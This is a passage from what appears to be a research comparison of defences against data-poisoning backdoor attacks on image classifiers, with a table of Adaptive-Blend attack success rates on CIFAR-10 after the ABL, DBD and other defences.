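| VIBE | BadNet with one target or all classes, Blend, WaNet, a frequency-based trigger, label-consistent, Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | Both adaptive attacks | Trigger aimed at the pre-training | −1.9 to +2.4 | 9.4 hours on CIFAR-100 |

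ISSBA and IAB generate a different trigger for each image. None of the main tests used vector labels or the label-smoothed attack of 2022, so the results for Adaptive-Blend are the closest evidence on spread labels. The next table gives Adaptive-Blend's success rate on CIFAR-10, in percent, after several defences. DBD and "Victim and Beneficiary" are earlier methods that split the data into trusted and untrusted parts.

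| Defence | LS² experiments, 0.3% poisoned | VIBE experiments, 1% poisoned | ABCS experiments, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 68.6 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| DBD | 22.4 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Victim and Beneficiary | not tested | 29.1 | 96.0 |
| The method under study | 2.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

ABL failed against Adaptive-Blend in all three sets of experiments and did better against ordinary Blend each time, as expected from the loss floor. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Adaptive-Blend also uses only part of the trigger during training, and a partial trigger is slower to learn even with hard labels. Results against Adaptive-Patch were less consistent. The attack's success rate after ABL was 47.3% in the LS² experiments and 0% in the VIBE experiments.

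DBD's results range from 6.1% to 99.9% for nominally the same attack on the same image set. The poisoning rate, network and implementation all differed between the three sets of experiments, so the low numbers in the bottom row can't be used to rank LS², ABCS and VIBE.
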